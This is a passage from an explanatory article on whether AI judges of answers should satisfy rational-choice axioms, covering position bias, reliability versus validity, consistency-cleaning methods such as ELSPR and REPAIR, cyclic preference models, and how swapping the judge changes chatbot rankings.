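| First choice, option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, option 2 | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, option 2 | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so the axiom requires the same decision in both choices. Many people choose option 1 the first time, because it guarantees them a million, and option 2 the second time. Slovic and Tversky gave students an argument against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom did so again.

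In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. The rules included standard axioms, such as transitivity and a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and contrary rules that served as a control. Most people wanted to follow the standard axioms, and few wanted to follow the contrary rules. When participants' later choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. They changed the choices much more often than they gave up the rule.

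The order of events may explain part of the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed a rule in the abstract, and people like to be consistent with what they have said. Slovic and Tversky's students had already made a choice and heard an argument against it. The axioms also differ in appeal, since the business executives in the 1968 study corrected their violations of transitivity more readily than their violations of some other axioms. Neither result can settle what rationality requires, because a whole group can reflect and still be wrong. But if someone understands a conflict between two choices and stands by both, that is a good reason to look for a value behind them before calling the pattern a mistake.

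Applying this test to a model requires a control like those in both experiments. A developer could show the judge two of its conflicting verdicts and ask which it would keep, then challenge some sound verdicts just as forcefully. If the judge backs down in both cases, the test shows only that it gives in to pressure. Ultimately, what matters is what the people who rely on the judge think on reflection.

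### Is coherence the right standard?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether coherent preferences should be the standard at all. It accepts Thornley and Petersen's replies to the money-pump argument for completeness, and concludes that rationality doesn't require preferences that fit a single utility function. It adds that we learn little from coherence, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour, even that of a machine that does nothing. Expected utility theory also covers only how to pursue preferences, not which preferences are acceptable.

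Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model this in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. A preference for A over B records only the outcome, so it can't show whether the person would make the same trade-off in another context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that developers often ask people to judge by one norm and then treat the replies as overall preferences.

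They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A judge of medical answers would apply the standards of good medical advice, even when most readers prefer reassurance.

The axioms are still useful under this proposal. An agreed standard that good answers are accurate, clear and brief doesn't specify how much clarity can make up for a small inaccuracy. A judge that settles this differently from pair to pair is applying the standard unevenly, and consistency tests can detect that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that within a single context, people are typically willing to weigh their values so that one utility function represents the result. That supports requiring a judge to be coherent for a fixed user and purpose, but not requiring it to rank all answers the same way for everyone.

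### Four breaches

A judge that reverses its verdict when two answers swap slots will often do so again when the comparison is repeated, as did the judge that kept picking the second slot. But the reversal fails the second test. If the judge explains that the second answer was clearer, it will say the same about the other answer after a swap. The only rule that predicts its verdicts is "prefer whatever comes second", and no user has a reason to want that.

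A decoy effect can also be stable. A is clearly better than the decoy, but that is no reason to prefer A to B. The decoy can justify that preference only if it carries information, as the cocaine did. A developer can check for this by removing the decoy and stating in the request whatever it might have revealed, such as the usual range of prices. If the preference for A remains, the judge was responding to the information. If it disappears, the decoy probably made A look good by comparison.

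The medicine judge's cycle is harder to dismiss. It will persist however many times the comparisons are repeated, and each verdict has a relevant reason, since the winner is ahead on two of the three criteria. Temkin could accept that our reasons for choosing sometimes have this structure. But the judge ignores how far ahead the winner is on each criterion, so it skips Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second stage, which is to weigh the criteria against each other. Its verdicts express three values but no view of how to trade them off, so they don't show which answer is best.

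Suppose a user is hosting clients at a restaurant and wants to spend little but, out of politeness, doesn't want to order the cheapest wine on the list. If the wines cost $30, $45 and $60, a good judge recommends the $45 bottle. If the restaurant has no $30 wine, it recommends the $60 bottle, so removing a wine it had rejected changes its choice. This violation of contraction consistency passes all three tests because the pattern is stable, the user can explain it, and most people would stand by it. The violation also disappears, as it should, when the clients can't see the list.

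The relevant menu is the restaurant's list, which may differ from the set of options in the judge's prompt. A system might show the judge only the $45 and $60 bottles because an earlier step discarded the $30 one. The clients will still see all three prices, so the judge should still choose the $45 bottle. It can do so if the request includes the full list as context. With that list fixed, the judge can satisfy contraction consistency on every set of options the system shows it and still give the user the polite choice.

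## Does a more consistent judge judge better?

A judge that scores answers by word count satisfies every axiom, whether it always prefers the longer answer or always prefers the shorter one. These two judges disagree on every pair of unequal length, so at most one of them can be a good judge, and we can't tell which from their consistency.

Such judges can still score quite well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that always choosing the shorter answer matches 59.7% of the labels in RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with one labelled as better. On MT-Bench, where people voted on chatbot answers, a predictor that used only surface features such as length and formatting matched 67.4% of the votes.

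### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out that a judge that always picked the answer in the first slot would be perfectly reliable. In about 541,000 judgments by 21 models, they found two models that partly behaved this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, yet their choices favoured one slot by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. None of the 21 models behaved like a judge that always picks the longer answer, since the correlation between verdict and difference in length was at most about 0.01.

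A swap test would detect a judge's bias towards one position. A judge that satisfies every axiom but overlooks what matters is harder to detect, because none of the axioms requires a verdict to change when an answer gets worse.

Chen and colleagues measure a judge's invariance separately from its sensitivity. Invariance, $S$, is the chance that the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, and sensitivity, $R$, is the chance that the verdict changes after an edit that should. They prove that any combination of the two is possible, so a judge with a high $S$ can still have a low $R$.

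They then had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader, such as changing "some loaves" to "all loaves", or more confident, such as changing "may cause" to "causes". Three people checked which edits made a claim go further. With the cut-offs set so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The judges detected a stronger quantifier 45% of the time and a deleted hedge 21% of the time. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the changes that mattered. Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

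Validity also depends on the task. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is correct.

### Which inconsistencies matter

Reliability could still be a useful warning sign if inconsistent judges tend to produce worse rankings. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker argue that the usual measures are poor guides because they give too much weight to close pairs. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihoods of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly that gap:

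$$\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}=\Delta.$$

If A should beat B 52% of the time, the log-odds gap is 0.08 and a win for B is hardly surprising. If A should win 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94, so a win for B counts about 37 times as much against the model, although a reversal rate would count both wins the same.

A wrong verdict on a clear-cut pair doesn't necessarily damage a ranking more than one on a close pair. When a judge compares every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their number of wins, and either error transfers one win. But when a judge makes several errors, it can matter which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose the true order is A-B-C-D, and two judges each get two of the six pairs wrong. One judge reverses only neighbours, preferring B to A and D to C. Its ranking is B-A-D-C, which keeps the better two answers on top. The other judge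 wrongly prefers both C and D to A. B and C then have two wins each and A and D have one each, so the best answer ties with the worst.

Brocai and Becker confirmed this in a simulation. Every simulated judge agreed with the simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges disagreed on different pairs. Judges whose disagreements fell more on pairs far apart in quality produced less accurate rankings. These differences shrank when overall agreement was higher, or when the judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people.

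They then tested six small models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families on two sets of 200 texts. One set contained school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The other contained essays by 10th-grade students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Each model judged pairs in both orders, and the researchers measured ranking accuracy as the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one. The table shows how well five measures tracked that accuracy across the 12 combinations of model and text set.

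| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Same verdict in both orders, furthest quarter of pairs | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Share of reversals that favour the first slot | 0.126 | 0.892 |
| Share of triples that violate transitivity | −0.608 | 0.174 |

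Only consistency on far-apart pairs clearly tracked accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case, giving the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading-passage pairs. Whenever its verdict reversed, it had picked the text shown first both times. But its ranking correlated at 0.676 with the teachers', close to the 0.691 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Treating Gemma's reversals as ties removed most of the harm they caused, and the remaining verdicts were enough to rank the texts.

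None of the models produced a measurable share of true cycles. Nearly all the transitivity violations were triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That pattern is fine if a tie means "too close to call". The violation rate therefore added little information beyond the reversals, and the two had a correlation of 0.93.

The study is too small to dismiss the other measures. With 12 data points, only very strong correlations are likely to pass the test, and 0.559 and −0.608 are not negligible. Before the correction for testing five measures at once, the p-value for intransitivity was about 0.04. The 12 points also come from only six models, and all the texts are educational. Both sets of texts cover a wide range of quality, whereas in best-of-$n$ selection the judge often compares mostly drafts of similar quality. To measure consistency on far-apart pairs, a developer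 also needs human ratings to identify those pairs, or pairs built to differ by a large, known amount.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found a closer link between consistency and accuracy. They reworded a comparison prompt ten times and found that the wordings with fewer reversals generally produced verdicts closer to people's. Part of that link is arithmetic, because when a judge reverses, one of its two verdicts must disagree with the human choice. A judge that reverses on 40% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 20% of its verdicts. Liu and colleagues also measured agreement pair by pair, which gives close pairs as much weight as distant ones.

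### Training a judge to be consistent

A more direct test is to make a judge more consistent and see whether its verdicts improve. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this by removing contradictory training data. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 models' answers to each question in both orders, and its verdicts became training labels for a smaller judge. For each question, the method works as follows:

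1. Draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, or arrows both ways if the two orders disagree.
2. Find each group of answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other and back again.
3. Rank the answers in each group by their number of wins.
4. Discard every label that conflicts with the new ranking.

This removed about 20% of the labels. With only the medicine judge's three verdicts, each answer would have one win, so the method would treat all three as tied and discard every label. The smaller judge would then learn nothing from the cycle about how to trade accuracy against clarity.

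On answers from seven other models, training on the cleaned labels reduced the share of answers in contradictory groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of labels instead made little difference. Ties can also put an answer in a contradictory group, so these figures aren't rates of true cycles.

Liu and colleagues' method, REPAIR, adds missing comparisons to the data instead of removing existing ones. They started with 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of the labels to simulate noise. For each source text, they ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. They then trained Llama 3 8B on all 30,900 comparisons that these rankings implied, including pairs nobody had compared.

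| Training data | Consistency measure | Consistency before and after | Human agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSPR | Answers in contradictory groups (lower is better) | 64.3% → 50.5% | 66.5% → 67.1% |
| REPAIR | Sets of five without a cycle | 91.9% → 95.4% | 70.3% → 70.1% |
| REPAIR, cut to the original amount of data | Sets of five without a cycle | 92.4% → 96.3% | 71.3% → 69.1% |

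Consistency improved each time, but agreement with people barely changed. ELSPR's gain of 0.6 points is about four questions on a test of about 650. REPAIR's loss of 2.2 points on the smaller data set is also weak evidence, because the test had only 200 cases. REPAIR raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 88.4% to 91.2% in one experiment and from 79.6% to 88.9% in the other. The starting figures differ by almost nine points although the training data were the same, so the 2.8-point gain could easily be chance.

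It makes sense that agreement barely moved, because cleaning the labels forces them to fit a ranking but adds no new information about which answers are good. Label-free consistency penalties such as Andrews's don't add any either. Imposing independence can even reduce accuracy, as it did when JEV answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label.

Consistency is more valuable when an algorithm relies on it. A sorting program makes fewer calls to the judge by assuming transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the program places A above C without comparing them. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to compare search results for relevance and used the model as the judge in such a program. REPAIR raised the correlation between the program's ranking and the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61, although pairwise accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 75.0%.

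### Models that can represent a cycle

ELSPR and REPAIR treat cycles as errors to remove, but a model that forecasts majority preferences should reproduce any cycles in them, which a Bradley–Terry model can't do. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which gives each answer $y$ a list of numbers, or vector, $v_y$. It scores a comparison as

$$s(y,y')=v_y^{\top}W\,v_{y'},\qquad W^{\top}=-W,$$

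and converts $s$ to a win probability with the usual logistic curve. The condition on $W$ makes the score skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the answers changes only its sign. If A has a 70% chance of beating B, then B has exactly a 30% chance of beating A. The model therefore satisfies order invariance by design but doesn't have to be transitive.

With two numbers per answer, each answer is an arrow in the plane. If two arrows have length 1 and point at angles $a$ and $b$, the score is $\sin(a-b)$ for a suitable $W$. If A, B and C point at 240°, 120° and 0°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87 and a win rate of 70%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with $2k$ numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores for $k$ answers.

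Now suppose a fourth answer, D, beats all three. Its hand would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of the others, but they are spread evenly around the clock, so no position works. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors make room for some combinations of a cycle and a dominant answer, but no fixed length is enough for all of them. They solve this by adding an ordinary score $r$ for each answer:

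$$s(y,y')=\underbrace{r(y)-r(y')}_{\text{transitive part}}+\underbrace{v_y^{\top}W\,v_{y'}}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

If D has a high enough $r$, it beats the other three whatever the cycle among them.

The earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60% shows how such a split works. The log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. Each answer's score is the average of its log-odds against all three answers, counting zero against itself. This gives 0.42 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.60 for C. The log-odds differ from the gaps between these scores by a pure cycle, which adds 0.61 to A over B, to B over C and to C over A. This cycle doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences, because pairs that are hard to compare also affect it.

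Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with three answers that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The models first learned to recognise the dominant answer, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster and ended up more accurate than the general preference model.

On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers, the gains were small:

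| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model (best version) | Combined model (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

It's doubtful that these gains come from representing cycles, since doing so helps little on a benchmark with right answers. The cyclic part should average to zero, but in the trained Gemma model it didn't. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up some of the transitive signal. With Llama, removing one of their design constraints raised one version's score by 0.6 points, so small changes to the architecture can matter about as much as the cyclic part.

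They also used these models to train a chatbot. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 46.8% with the combined model and a new training algorithm, compared with 40.9% with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% with the general preference model, both under an older algorithm. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, so the result depends on whether its judgments are valid.

### Does the ranking survive a change of judge?

A round robin stops a leaderboard from depending on one baseline model, but the ranking can still depend on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare pairs of answers from nine chatbots on 4,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A Chatbot Arena visitor had already voted on each pair. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Han and Kim registered the common expectation that judges who disagree with people on many individual answers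 will still rank the chatbots in nearly the same order.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same result on three runs | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.67 |
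| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.17 |

A tau of 0.89 means that two of the 36 pairs of chatbots are in a different order from the human ranking, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means 15. Opus was the least affected by presentation order but didn't come closest to the human ranking. Repeatability correlates better with tau than resistance to order effects does, but the two most repeatable judges were also the only ones that ran at temperature zero, so the settings may explain the correlation.

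A judge can favor one company's style and still satisfy every axiom, because if it adds the same bonus to every answer in that style, its verdicts still fit a single list of scores. Han and Kim found such leanings. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's chatbots well above what human votes supported. Visitors' votes placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine chatbots, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth.

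Comparing judges from different companies can expose such a lean. Han and Kim tested this on the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna, using the 23 pairs of chatbots where the human votes had a clear winner. Luna found a clear winner on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to confirm Luna's result left eight pairs with a winner, seven of them right, and 15 with no result. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 pairs right and made the same mistake on the last one, so requiring them to agree didn't remove it. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

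Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to disagree with people on the same prompts. On prompts where none of them declared a tie, all three judges disagreed with the visitor 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Some of this overlap may come from shared bias, but we can't distinguish that from the effect of careless or unusual votes by visitors using this data.

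Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix a judge that tends to favor the wrong chatbot. With 25 verdicts per pair of chatbots, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna still failed to do so on 16 pairs at the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

The study has only nine chatbots, and much of the benefit of a second judge came from filtering out Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off. The human votes measure what visitors liked, which may not be what was correct. Han and Kim suggest that Opus and Sonnet may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than visitors do, but could not test this. A developer who wants to predict visitors' votes has good reason to choose Haiku or Flash-Lite, but one who wants correct answers would need correctness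 labels before choosing any of the five.
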